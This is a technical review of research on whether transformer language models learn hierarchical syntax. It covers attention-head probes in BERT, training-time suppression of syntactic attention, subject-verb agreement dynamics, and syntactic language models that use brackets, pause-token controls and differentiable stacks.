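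Some models in the bracket test also followed a rule that nobody had designed into it. Of 30 one-layer models trained without weight decay, a penalty on large weights, 18 judged the test strings by their first bracket alone. The same models were at least 99% accurate on the training strings, even though this rule would have failed on many of them. A model can therefore follow different rules on familiar and unfamiliar input.

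Li and colleagues studied question formation in 79 six-layer transformers that differed almost only in their random starting conditions. They looked for a head in the first three layers that attended to the main auxiliary just before the model produced the question. Of the 59 models with such a head, 76% generalized hierarchically, and 85% of all hierarchical models had one. These figures imply that about 53 of the 79 models (67%) generalized hierarchically, so models with the head were only modestly more likely than average to do so. In the familiar sentences used to find the head, the main auxiliary is also the first one, so the attention pattern alone does not justify calling it a "main auxiliary" head.

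Ablating these heads changed hierarchical accuracy by less than one percentage point on average, and performance on familiar sentences stayed perfect. Either the models did not need these heads or other components compensated for their removal. In both experiments, an attention pattern helped predict behaviour but did not show what mechanism produced it.

### Two readings of hierarchical success

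Murty and colleagues take the late improvement as strong evidence that transformers learn hierarchical structure and use it. Their best argument is that the training data contained no questions formed across a relative clause on the subject, so the successful models could not have memorized the answers. These models also stopped following the linear rule, even though it fits the training data as well as the hierarchical rule does.

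Alternatively, the models may have learned a cue that identifies the same word as the tree structure does. Yedetore and colleagues warn that success on their own tests would not rule this out. In pairs such as "Are the children who are talking sleeping?" and "Are the children who talking are sleeping?", a model could prefer the correct version just because "who talking" is rare. Having the model generate the question's first word removes that clue, but others remain.

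Tense reinflection is especially open to this objection because its sentences all begin with the subject, so another linear rule, agreeing with the first noun, also gives the right main verb. In question formation, a model could front the first auxiliary that is outside a relative clause if it kept track of whether that clause had ended.

The results therefore rule out only the linear rules tested, and only for the runs that succeeded. They do not show that those runs use constituent structure. More demanding sentences could narrow the possible explanations. In "The president who can smile will lead those who would sing", an example from Petty and Frank, the main auxiliary is neither the first nor the last. Nesting one relative clause in another would also test whether a model simply tracks whether a clause has ended. In "The newts who the yak who does swim doesn't see do fly", a model that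 treats the clause as finished after "swim" would front "doesn't", whereas the tree requires "do".

If a model passed such tests, researchers could edit its internal representation to make "doesn't" the main auxiliary. If the model relies on the tree, it should then begin the question with "Doesn't".

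## When syntactic attention appears in training and whether grammar depends on it

In experiments by Murty and colleagues, small transformers began to follow the hierarchical rule long after they had mastered their training examples. A late change in behaviour like this could depend on an earlier change inside the model. Researchers have looked for such a link in BERT, where some attention heads come to specialise in attending to a word's syntactic neighbours, a pattern known as syntactic attention structure. Researchers can test whether grammar depends on this structure by interfering with it during training.

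### Reading a parse from attention alone

*What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) tested whether the attention heads of BERT-base pick out syntactic neighbours, using newspaper sentences with known parses. For each of the 144 heads, it checked whether words attended most to their parents (the words they depend on) and whether parents attended most to their dependents. This method needs no trained probe. The baseline always picked the word at a fixed distance, with the best distance chosen for each type of link.

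| Type of link | Best attention head (%) | Fixed distance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Article and noun | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Verb and direct object | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Preposition and its object | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| Adjective and noun | 75.6 | 68.3 |
| Noun modifying another noun | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| Subject and verb | 58.5 | 45.5 |
| All links, using one head | 34.5 | 26.3 |

Some heads match one type of link very well, but no single head comes close to a full parse. When Clark and colleagues trained a probe to combine all the heads, with fixed word vectors as an additional input, it found the right parent for 77% of words.

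Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, found similar specialized heads in BERT-large and RoBERTa. BERT-large's best head for direct objects scored 86.4%, compared with 40.5% for always guessing the word at a fixed distance. For adjectives and adverbs, the advantage was only about five points. The best head for linking a verb to an adverbial clause, such as one beginning with "because", scored only 26.6%. They also built a complete tree from each head's attention weights. Even with the correct root supplied, the best trees were only slightly better than one that always branches to the right.

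Later studies summarise these specialists in one number, the unlabeled attachment score (UAS). They select the head that best matches each type of link, then calculate the percentage of all links that these heads get right. If the selected heads got 90% of 60 article links and 60% of 40 subject links right, the UAS would be (54 + 24) / 100 = 78%. The calculation requires knowing the type of each link in advance, and the guesses need not form a tree. A high UAS therefore means that heads track particular relations. A head that always attends from an article to the next noun would add to the score without representing any phrases.

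### A sudden rise in BERT

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, retrained BERT-base from three random starting points and saved copies along the way. They analysed the first 300,000 steps, because later training was often numerically unstable. To date a sudden change in a measure f, they looked for the step t with the sharpest upward bend, which maximises

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

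If UAS were 10% at step 15,000, 12% at step 20,000 and 40% at step 25,000, the bend at step 20,000 would be 28 − 2 = 26 points.

The loss dropped steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. UAS jumped as this drop began, then levelled off. BLiMP accuracy then started to rise sharply while the loss was still falling, and reached an average of 74% by step 100,000. The same order appeared in all three runs, and also when Chen and colleagues replaced accuracy with continuous measures, such as the average attention on syntactic neighbours, so the jumps are not just an effect of counting answers as right or wrong.

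The jump also depends on the amount of training data. In *Attention Head Specialization*, Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) trained a smaller BERT on fixed datasets of different sizes and took the best checkpoint from each run. UAS rose sharply over a limited range of dataset sizes, so a model with too little data may not develop these heads however long it trains. They also showed, in a simplified mathematical model, that heads can become different from one another just by fitting noise in the training sample, so distinct attention patterns are not enough to show that the heads have learned anything useful.

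Barez and colleagues cite the order of events in BERT as a reason to monitor models internally, since internal changes might give early warning of new abilities. The order alone is weak evidence that grammar depends on syntactic attention, because both could result from some other change during the drop in loss and take different amounts of time to appear.

### Training with syntactic attention suppressed or promoted

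To test for dependence, Chen and colleagues added a term to BERT's loss:

loss = word-prediction loss + λ × Σ γ(i, j)

The sum covers every pair of words that an automatic parser links. For each pair, γ is the strongest attention from word i to word j in any head, plus the strongest attention in the other direction. If these were 0.6 and 0.5 for "keys" and "rust", γ would be 1.1. A positive λ penalises this attention and a negative λ rewards it. The table gives averages over three runs.

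| Syntactic attention | Loss, 100,000 steps | BLiMP (%) | Loss, 300,000 steps | BLiMP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74 | 1.55 | 75 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 74 | 2.17 | 77 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67 | 1.76 | 62 |
| Suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75 | 1.55 | 76 |

Suppressing syntactic attention throughout training lowered BLiMP accuracy by 7 points at 100,000 steps and by 13 at 300,000, and the sudden rise in accuracy did not clearly occur. The later figures have standard errors of up to 5 points, so the gap may not have grown. The suppressed models scored 62%, about the same as the 5-gram model of Warstadt and colleagues.

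General damage to the model does not explain this decline in grammar well. The suppressed models predicted words better than the promoted ones, with a loss of 2.02 against 2.39, but scored worse on the BLiMP grammar benchmark. Promoting syntactic attention did not clearly improve grammar either, so more of it is not always better.

When Chen and colleagues suppressed syntactic attention, the loss still dropped suddenly, starting at about 6,000 steps, earlier than in ordinary training. They attribute this to an alternative strategy that relies more on distant context and normally competes with syntactic attention. This suggested that suppressing syntactic attention briefly might help. Suppressing it for the first 3,000 steps gave a slightly lower loss at 100,000 steps, but the advantage had disappeared by 300,000. They chose 3,000 steps from several options because it gave the lowest loss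 at 100,000, which may exaggerate the benefit.

Models did worst on both loss and grammar when suppression of syntactic attention stopped during the drop at about 6,000 steps. When suppression lasted longer, the usual jump in syntactic attention never occurred, yet Chen and colleagues describe the damage to loss and BLiMP scores as limited. This is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that syntactic attention is necessary for grammatical ability, and they acknowledge that models eventually learn other ways to represent some of what it provides.

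### What the suppression might have removed

The experiment is much stronger evidence than the order of events that grammatical performance depends on syntactic attention, because the researchers changed syntactic attention and grammatical performance changed with it. When they delayed the rise in syntactic attention by different amounts, BLiMP accuracy still rose after it did.

The main weakness is that syntactic neighbours are usually close together in the sentence, so the penalty also discourages attention to nearby words, and the suppressed models did pay less attention to them. These models may have failed on BLiMP because they had trouble using local word order, which matters for many of its sentences whether or not a model represents syntax. Chen and colleagues accept that the penalty may have affected something closely associated with syntactic attention instead. A useful control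 would penalise attention between syntactically unlinked words that are equally far apart. If BLiMP accuracy fell just as much, the loss of syntactic attention would not be needed to explain the result.

The penalty could also miss some syntactic attention, because it counts only the strongest head in each direction. Several heads that each attend weakly to the subject could pass on its grammatical number while adding little to the penalty. So the suppressed models' remaining grammatical ability is weak evidence that they did not use attention to syntactic neighbours.

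Chen and colleagues also compared 25 publicly available BERT models that differed only in their random seeds. UAS did not correlate significantly with BLiMP accuracy or loss. The reported R² for BLiMP, −317, is impossible for an ordinary line fitted to the same data, so its size should not be taken literally. The lack of correlation is compatible with the suppression experiment, because ordinary training gives all of these models syntactic attention, and they might all have enough that small differences no longer matter. In the promoted models, BLiMP accuracy began to rise before syntactic attention had levelled off, which also suggests that grammar needs only a certain amount of it.

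BERT predicts masked words, but a similar result exists for models that predict the next word. In *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) trained two-layer GPT-2 models with the same kind of penalty at two strengths. The stronger penalty kept UAS near zero and gave the lowest BLiMP scores, while the weaker one had an intermediate effect. These results make chance a less likely explanation, but the experiment has the same problem with nearby words.

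In the ordinary GPT-2 models, BLiMP accuracy began to rise after about 4 million tokens of training, before syntactic attention jumped between 16 and 64 million tokens. Accuracy rose again after the jump. Some of what BLiMP measures therefore does not depend on that jump, and simple word statistics may account for part of the early improvement.

### Agreement errors that an average hides

A model can replace one simple rule with another without changing its average accuracy. The table shows how three rules for choosing between "is" and "are" would perform on four sentence beginnings.

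| Sentence beginning | Always "is" | Agree with the nearest noun | Agree with the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| The key to the cabinet | right | right | right |
| The key to the cabinets | right | wrong | right |
| The keys to the cabinet | wrong | wrong | right |
| The keys to the cabinets | wrong | right | right |
| Average | 50% | 50% | 100% |

In *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, Michaelov and Arnett (2025) found a similar sequence in Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, using ten random seeds per size. At first the models almost always preferred "is", which is about 2.5 times as common as "are" in their training data. Between about steps 128 and 512, they became much better at sentences that start like "The keys to the cabinets", but worse at ones that start like "The key to the cabinets". Accuracy then improved on all sentence types.

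Most other verbs are more common in the plural form. "Admire", for example, appears almost nine times as often as "admires". With these verbs, the models started with the plural and then began to follow the nearest noun. Their initial use of the plural is good evidence that frequency explains the pattern, since a general preference for singular verbs would not produce it. Michaelov and Arnett describe the study as exploratory, and they tested only attractors in prepositional phrases.

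Average accuracy improved little until steps 256 to 512, although the models' choices had already begun to change. BLiMP averages can hide similar changes. Chen and colleagues report that BERT's accuracy on some BLiMP tasks fell as syntactic attention appeared, while the overall average rose sharply only later. Researchers would have to measure sentences with and without a mismatched attractor separately to find out what syntactic attention contributes to agreement. If suppressing syntactic attention mainly lowered accuracy on the sentences that the nearest-noun rule gets wrong, that would be better evidence that it helps a model find the subject.

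Other grammatical skills may involve different heads. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) tracks attention from a critical word to the earlier word that determines its form. It reports that this attention changed mainly in a few heads around the time models learned a grammatical pattern, and that the strongest heads differed between patterns. The penalty used on BERT covers all types of link at once, so it cannot show which heads matter for which skill.

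### Human reading times

People tend to read a word more slowly when it is harder to predict, so researchers can test how well a language model's surprisal predicts reading times. Early in training, this fit improves as the model gets better at predicting words, but later it often declines even though the model's word predictions keep improving. An earlier study had found that the fit peaked at about two billion words of training.

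Aoyama and Wilcox instead link the peak to the sudden appearance of specialised attention heads, including syntactic ones. Varying model size and batch size moved this transition to very different points in training, and the best fit moved with it in three of four collections of reading times. A model without attention layers showed no decline in fit.

The specialised heads might harm the fit directly, or their appearance might change what the model learns afterwards. To test the first possibility, Aoyama and Wilcox ablated heads one at a time in models from several stages of training. How syntactic a head was did not reliably predict the effect of removing it, and no correlation remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. However, suppressing syntactic attention during training generally improved the finished models' fit, but did not always prevent the decline.

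This is some evidence that the transition affects later learning, but the contrast is not conclusive, because ablating one head may have little effect if other heads can perform the same function, whereas the penalty acts on all heads throughout training. The suppressed models predicted reading times better but scored worse on BLiMP, so a better fit to human reading times does not mean that a model has learned more grammar.

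### Needed for learning or needed for use

A model might need syntactic attention to learn a skill but not to use that skill afterward. Timkey and Linzen (2026), in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, raise this possibility after testing four heads in the fully trained GPT-2 small that tend to attend from verbs to their subjects. In sentence openings such as "The woman by the window is", they forced these heads to attend from the verb only to "window". If the heads determine what GPT-2 treats as the subject, the model should then prefer "dusty" to "amused" as the next word.

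They measured the preference on a scale where 1 matches "The woman is" and 0 matches "The window is". The average fell from 0.94 to 0.72, which still clearly favors the true subject. The effect was not significantly larger than that of redirecting four random heads when they compared pairs of words like "amused" and "dusty", but it was when they measured changes across the whole vocabulary. The heads therefore seem to have some influence, but GPT-2 can find the subject without them.

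Part of the reason may be that the intervention left information about the subject accessible. In a causal model, the vector at "window" can already contain information about "woman", which comes earlier, so a head forced to attend to "window" might still retrieve it. Another possibility is that the syntactic heads mattered more earlier in training and are now partly left over from that stage. Timkey and Linzen could not test this because GPT-2's training checkpoints are not public. The idea is plausible because Yao and colleagues found in Pythia-1b that the components responsible for agreement can change after the behaviour has stabilised.

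Suppressing a structure during training tests whether a model can learn without it, while ablating the structure after training tests whether the finished model depends on it. The results can differ because a finished model may depend on a structure it could have learned to do without, or may no longer use one it needed earlier. The BERT experiment is therefore evidence about how grammar develops, but it cannot show whether a finished BERT uses its syntactic heads to choose a verb.

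Researchers could separate these possibilities by redirecting the same kind of heads at many checkpoints of one model, such as Pythia, and measuring agreement at each. A large effect early in training that later disappeared would suggest that the heads had helped the model learn and then become unnecessary. Researchers would have to identify the heads again at each checkpoint and look for others that had taken over, because a fixed set of heads could lose its effect even if the model still relied on syntactic attention.

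## Comparing ordinary transformers with models given explicit syntax

Chen and colleagues suppressed syntactic attention in BERT to see what the model would lose. The opposite experiment gives a transformer syntactic trees, or a component suited to building them, and measures how much it improves on an ordinary transformer trained on the same text. If the addition helps, the ordinary model had probably learned syntactic structure incompletely or not at all. If it doesn't help, either the ordinary model had learned enough structure for the test, or the test did not require any.

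Both inferences can fail. Writing brackets into a sentence makes it two or three times as long, so the model does more computation for each word. The brackets usually come from a parser that learned from human-annotated trees, so they also add information that plain text lacks. The extra computation or the added information could raise a score even if the ordinary model's own structure has no gap. A design may also supply trees but remove something else the model needs, which would hide the trees' benefit. Because researchers train the two models separately, a difference in scores does not show what happens inside the ordinary one.

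### Brackets in the text

A syntactic language model predicts a sentence together with its parse. In the simplest design, the brackets are extra tokens and the transformer is otherwise unchanged. The running example becomes

`(S (NP The keys (PP to (NP the cabinet NP) PP) NP) (VP rust VP) S)`

where S is a sentence, and NP, PP and VP are noun, prepositional and verb phrases. The six words are now 16 tokens, which the model predicts from left to right.

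Sartran, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Grammars*, also use the brackets to control attention. They write each closing bracket twice:

`(S (NP The keys (PP to (NP the cabinet NP) NP) PP) PP) NP) NP) (VP rust VP) VP) S) S)`

The first copy uses composing attention. It attends only to the parts of the phrase it closes and combines them into one vector, which replaces them for all later tokens. Every other token uses stack attention and can attend only to open brackets, the words of unfinished phrases and the vectors of completed phrases. In the table, square brackets mark a composed vector.

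| Token | What it can attend to, besides itself |
|---|---|
| First `NP)` after "cabinet" | `(NP`, the, cabinet |
| First `PP)` | `(PP`, to, [the cabinet] |
| First `NP)` that closes the subject | `(NP`, The, keys, [to the cabinet] |
| `(VP`, where the model predicts the verb | the start marker, `(S`, [The keys to the cabinet] |

When the model chooses "rust", it cannot directly access "keys" or "cabinet", so it has to get the plural from the vector for the whole subject. "Keys" enters that vector directly, while "cabinet" has to pass through two smaller phrases first. This favours agreement with "keys" but does not guarantee it, because the singular number of "cabinet" could still reach the vector.

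### Depths, learned trees and stacks

*Pushdown Layers* (Murty, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) leaves the text unchanged and keeps the parse on a separate tape, which records each word's depth in the tree so far. After "The keys to the", the tape holds 1, 1, 0, 0, because only "The keys" has formed a phrase. When the model predicts "cabinet", it also predicts which earlier phrase to attach the word to. If that phrase is "The keys", everything from there to "cabinet" becomes one phrase and the tape changes to 2, 2, 2, 3, 3.

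The model learns a vector for each depth and adds it to the word's vector before computing the word's attention key. "Keys" and "cabinet" have different depths, 2 and 3, so a head can learn to prefer "keys", though it doesn't have to. A parser supplies the correct attachments during training, and the model makes the attachments itself after training.

On Dyck-(20,10), Murty and colleagues found that learning to predict attachments was not enough for an ordinary transformer to match a model whose attention could use them. They trained both models to predict the attachments, but the ordinary transformer had no tape to read them from. On strings nested 15 to 50 levels deep, it chose the right closing bracket 40.6% of the time, compared with 68.3% for the model with Pushdown Layers.

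Other designs do not need a parser once training is over, or at all:

- **Latent-tree pretraining.** The Generative Pretrained Structured Transformers of Xiang Hu and colleagues (2024) learn their trees during pretraining. They use binary trees and only closing brackets, so the example becomes `The keys ) to the cabinet ) ) ) rust )`. At each bracket, a small separate network combines the last two phrases into one vector. The trees need not match those of a linguist.
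- **Tree regularization.** This adds a term to the training loss that rewards activations for fitting a supplied parse. The finished model reads plain text with ordinary attention, which makes for a clean comparison. The reward for syntactic attention that Chen and colleagues gave BERT was a related idea, and it did not clearly improve grammar.
- **Differentiable stacks.** These replace the attention in one or more layers with a stack that the model learns to operate. Training needs no trees, only the usual word predictions.

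A differentiable stack has to allow small adjustments during training, so its actions are a matter of degree. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.7 to adding a new vector, 0.2 to leaving the stack alone and 0.1 to removing the top item. A superposition stack then returns

0.7 × new vector + 0.2 × old top + 0.1 × item below it

A nondeterministic stack follows many possible sequences of actions and averages the items they leave on top. Each sequence can take a different action at the same word, depending on its earlier actions, so the stack can track several parses of an ambiguous sentence at once.

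### Scoring a sentence that has many parses

An ordinary model gives a sentence one probability. A syntactic language model gives a probability to the sentence with a particular tree, so the probability of the sentence alone is a sum:

p(sentence) = Σ p(sentence, tree)

If a sentence had two possible trees, with probabilities of 0.0006 and 0.0002, the sentence's probability would be their sum, 0.0008. Real sentences have far too many possible trees to list, so researchers usually add up the probabilities of 300 trees that a parser proposes. This total can be lower than the sentence's full probability but not higher.

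Computing a word's surprisal requires a search through unfinished trees. The usual method keeps the 300 most probable ones after each word. If their probabilities add up to 0.004 before "rust" and 0.001 after it, the surprisal of "rust" is −log₂(0.001 / 0.004), or 2 bits. The search compares trees that have reached the same word. Comparing them at the same token would favour trees that keep opening brackets before the next word, because brackets are much easier to predict than words.

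### Gains in smaller models

Sartran and colleagues trained 100 models of each design, all with 252 million parameters, on about 40 million words of news text. They tested the models on the syntactic generalization (SG) suites of Jennifer Hu and colleagues (2020), which compare surprisals. For example, the last verb should be more surprising in "The painting that the artist deteriorated painted" than in "The painting that the artist painted deteriorated". The table also gives perplexity, a measure of word prediction where lower is better.

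| Model | SG (%) | Perplexity, single sentences | Perplexity, documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 69.5 | 31.2 | 23.1 |
| Brackets, ordinary attention | 80.2 | 29.8 | 22.1 |
| Transformer Grammar | 82.5 | 30.3 | 26.3 |

Most of the gain in grammar comes from the brackets, and restricted attention adds about two points. The restriction hurts performance on documents, where the model can access an earlier sentence only through a single vector. Transformer Grammars were worse at predicting rare words and words that had appeared in earlier sentences. A phrase vector evidently loses details that an ordinary transformer can retrieve from the original word.

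The trees had to be correct to improve SG scores. When Sartran and colleagues used trees that always branched left, always branched right or had their structure reversed, scores fell to between 52% and 64%, lower than with plain text. Longer input alone therefore does not explain the gain. But wrong trees can mislead a model, so this control does not show how much the extra computation helps.

Sartran and colleagues emphasise that their model also beat much larger ones without trees, including Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, which scored 79.7%. But Chinchilla came within a point of the small model with brackets and ordinary attention, so more parameters and text made up for nearly all of the advantage from brackets. The scoring also differed, since only the syntactic models' probabilities were summed over trees from a parser.

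*A Systematic Study of Compositional Syntactic Transformer Language Models* (Zhao, Xve and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 designs that build a vector for each phrase. The designs combine four choices: whether every phrase has exactly two parts, whether the text includes opening brackets, whether the main transformer or a separate module builds the phrase vectors, and whether the parts of a finished phrase stay visible. All the models were about the size of GPT-2 small.

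Their SG scores ranged from 40.8% to 82.4%, compared with 64.1% for plain text and 73.1% for brackets with ordinary attention. The four designs that scored below plain text all used a separate module to combine phrases with varying numbers of parts, and the module apparently failed to learn how to do this. Testing only one of these four would have suggested that trees are harmful, when the problem was how the model used them.

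Hiding the parts of finished phrases raised SG scores in all four comparisons that used binary trees but worsened perplexity in all eight comparisons. It also lowered scores on news summaries, which were graded by the average of three standard measures of overlap with a human summary. Plain text scored 18.8, and brackets with ordinary attention scored highest at 20.9. Every design tested that hid the parts of finished phrases scored below plain text.

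The Generative Pretrained Structured Transformer corresponds to one of the 16 designs, which scored 80.1% on SG. However, Zhao and colleagues trained their version on trees from a parser, so this score does not measure whether a model can find useful trees on its own.

### Separating syntax from extra computation

*A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 configurations and added a better control for computation. The control model receives one or two pause tokens after each word token. These carry no information but give the model more positions to compute at before predicting the next word. One pause per word token doubles the length of the text, and two triple it. Brackets make the text about 2.4 times as long, or 3.2 times if closing brackets are doubled.

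The table shows results for models with 100 million parameters trained on BBC news. Summary scores use the same three-measure average as before.

| Input | Attention | BLiMP (%) | SG (%) | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | ordinary | 70.8 | 69.8 | 22.0 |
| Brackets | ordinary | 81.0 | 81.4 | 22.8 |
| Closing brackets doubled | ordinary | 81.5 | 79.5 | 23.0 |
| Closing brackets tripled | ordinary | 83.4 | 81.6 | 22.4 |
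| Closing brackets only | ordinary | 81.0 | 85.4 | 22.4 |
| Adjacent closing brackets merged | ordinary | 81.4 | 78.3 | 22.7 |
| Shuffled brackets | ordinary | 67.8 | 76.6 | 21.6 |
| Closing brackets doubled | Transformer Grammar | 83.3 | 79.2 | 20.2 |
| Closing brackets doubled | composing, phrase parts stay visible | 81.8 | 78.6 | 21.9 |
| Closing brackets doubled | same, with both closing brackets visible | 83.6 | 78.7 | 22.1 |
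| Closing brackets doubled | half ordinary heads, half Transformer Grammar | 82.8 | 78.8 | 22.2 |
| Closing brackets doubled | half composing with visible parts, half Transformer Grammar | 83.1 | 75.8 | 21.9 |
| One pause per word token | ordinary | 70.9 | 75.1 | 22.4 |
| Two pauses per word token | ordinary | 72.6 | 77.0 | 22.3 |

Correct brackets raised BLiMP accuracy by at least ten points in every configuration, while pauses raised it by less than two. On the SG suites, pauses alone added five to seven points, about half the gain from correct brackets, and shuffled brackets added nearly seven. Without these controls, the whole gain from correct brackets on the SG suites would have looked like an effect of syntax.

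Wang and colleagues trained the shuffled-bracket model on text with brackets scattered among the words but tested it on plain text. The unfamiliar format may have lowered the model's BLiMP score, which makes that score weaker evidence. They also tested their own version of Pushdown Layers, which scored 76.8% on BLiMP and 74.9% on SG but had a much higher perplexity than the plain-text model (19.3 against 15.4).

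Wang and colleagues then trained five models with a billion parameters each on about 100 billion tokens of educational web text, not counting brackets and pauses. They did not test Transformer Grammar attention at this size. The second column of the table shows average accuracy on 11 multiple-choice benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning.

| Input, with ordinary attention | 11 benchmarks (%) | BLiMP (%) | SG (%) |
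|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 53.20 | 79.65 | 88.01 |
| Brackets | 53.56 | 81.79 | 89.95 |
| Closing brackets doubled | 55.88 | 80.98 | 89.00 |
| One pause per word token | 55.17 | 80.83 | 86.54 |
| Two pauses per word token | 55.80 | 80.36 | 86.59 |

The model with doubled closing brackets beat the plain-text model by 2.7 points on the benchmarks, but the model with two pauses did almost as well. Without BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, the pause model was slightly ahead. At this size, the advantage outside grammar can therefore come from extra computation alone. Brackets kept a small advantage in grammar. They led one pause by 1.0 point on BLiMP and 3.4 on SG, and doubled brackets led two pauses by 0.6 and 2.4. Each figure comes from a single trained model.

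On the agreement part of the SG suites, however, plain text scored highest, with 87.7% against 86.0% for brackets and 80.7% for doubled brackets. These scores are all multiples of 1/57, so the test probably has 57 items, which would mean plain text beat brackets by one item. Brackets did better than plain text on sentences that mislead the reader at first, scoring 98.0% against 93.4%.

Bracketed text led plain text on the SG suites by 11.6 points at 100 million parameters, 2.6 at 500 million and 1.9 at a billion. On BLiMP it led by 10.2, 10.5 and 2.1. Wang and colleagues warn that their experiments do not isolate scale. The 500-million-parameter models saw less than a tenth as much text as the smaller ones, and the largest had a different corpus and tokenizer. The larger plain models may have learned the missing structure for themselves, but the lead would also shrink if they had only learned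 better cues from word order and those cues were enough to pass the tests.

Wang and colleagues suggest three reasons why brackets help models that use ordinary attention. Predicting brackets may teach the model where phrases begin and end, closing brackets may give it a place to summarise each phrase, and complex sentences get more brackets and hence more computation. Only the first two reasons involve syntactic structure, and the experiments do not distinguish among the three.

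### A stack without any trees

If a model improves after training on trees, it may have learned something from them that it did not learn from plain text. DuSell and Cotterell (2025) avoid this problem in *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks* by giving a transformer a stack but no parses. They trained five-layer models with about 200,000 parameters on question formation and a version of tense reinflection in which every verb uses a form of "do". As in the earlier experiments, the training examples fit both a hierarchical and a linear rule.

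The table shows the probability the models gave each answer on the test sentences, averaged over five runs. The stack is nondeterministic and is in the third layer.

| Task and answer | Ordinary transformer (%) | With stack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Question, whole answer by the hierarchical rule | 0.5 | 31.8 |
| Question, whole answer by the linear rule | 11.2 | 1.8 |
| Question, right first word | 64.5 | 73.2 |
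| Tense, whole answer by the hierarchical rule | 14.5 | 41.6 |
| Tense, whole answer by the linear rule | 85.2 | 52.1 |

On questions, the stack most clearly improved the accuracy of whole answers. The ordinary transformer usually began with the right auxiliary but almost never completed the question correctly. The difference in first-word accuracy between the two models was small compared with the variation between runs. On tense, the stack made the model follow the hierarchical rule much more often, but on average it still followed the linear rule more often. A second stack layer raised first-word accuracy on questions to 86.2% but lowered the share of hierarchical answers on tense to 16.5%.

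A stack therefore makes hierarchical generalization more likely without producing a general preference for it. The experiment also measures only the models' answers, so it doesn't show what the stack holds. A model could use the stack to store an auxiliary until the relative clause ended, rather than to hold the sentence's phrases. To find out how a model uses the stack, researchers would have to read the items on it at each word and replace them.

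### What the parser contributes

A parser can help a syntactic language model by supplying parses for training, adding parses to the input at test time, or choosing the trees used for scoring. Only the help during training is relevant to what a model can learn. When Zhao and colleagues tested models on summarization, the syntactic models read each article with its parse, while the plain model read only the words. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the syntactic models may have scored higher because of this extra information rather than because they wrote better.

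Brackets can also reveal part of the answer. In the running example, the parser places `(VP` before "rust", which reveals that a verb phrase is coming. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, Wang and colleagues included the brackets in each candidate answer but counted only the probabilities of the words. The model therefore did not have to predict the brackets, even though the parser had chosen them after seeing the answer. When they counted the brackets too, average accuracy on eight benchmarks fell by 2.2 points for the model with single brackets and by 0.6 points for the one with doubled closing brackets. The second drop was within the range of chance.

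On BLiMP, the parser can inflate a syntactic model's score in a less obvious way. It proposes 300 trees for each sentence of a pair, and the model adds up their probabilities. If the proposals for "The cats annoys Tim" miss the trees to which the model gives the highest probability, the ungrammatical sentence scores too low and the model looks better at grammar than it is. Plain models don't sum over trees, so they can't benefit from this error. The SG scores of Wang and colleagues are less exposed to it, because the syntactic models searched for their own trees. This difference may partly explain why, at 500 million parameters, brackets led by 10.5 points on BLiMP but only 2.6 on SG. The BLiMP method doesn't always produce a large lead, though, since it gave one of only 2.1 points at a billion parameters.

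The parser also makes errors, and Wang and colleagues did not measure how these affected their models. A small gain could mean that the plain model had little need for explicit syntax or that the trees were too inaccurate to help.

Brackets in the input make it easier to test whether a model uses a parse. To run this test on BERT with the sentence "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling", Tucker and colleagues had to edit activations through a probe. With a bracketed model, a researcher could bracket the same words according to each parse and see whether the verb the model rates more likely changed from "was" to "were". A change would show that the model uses the tree it is given, which a higher benchmark score would not show.
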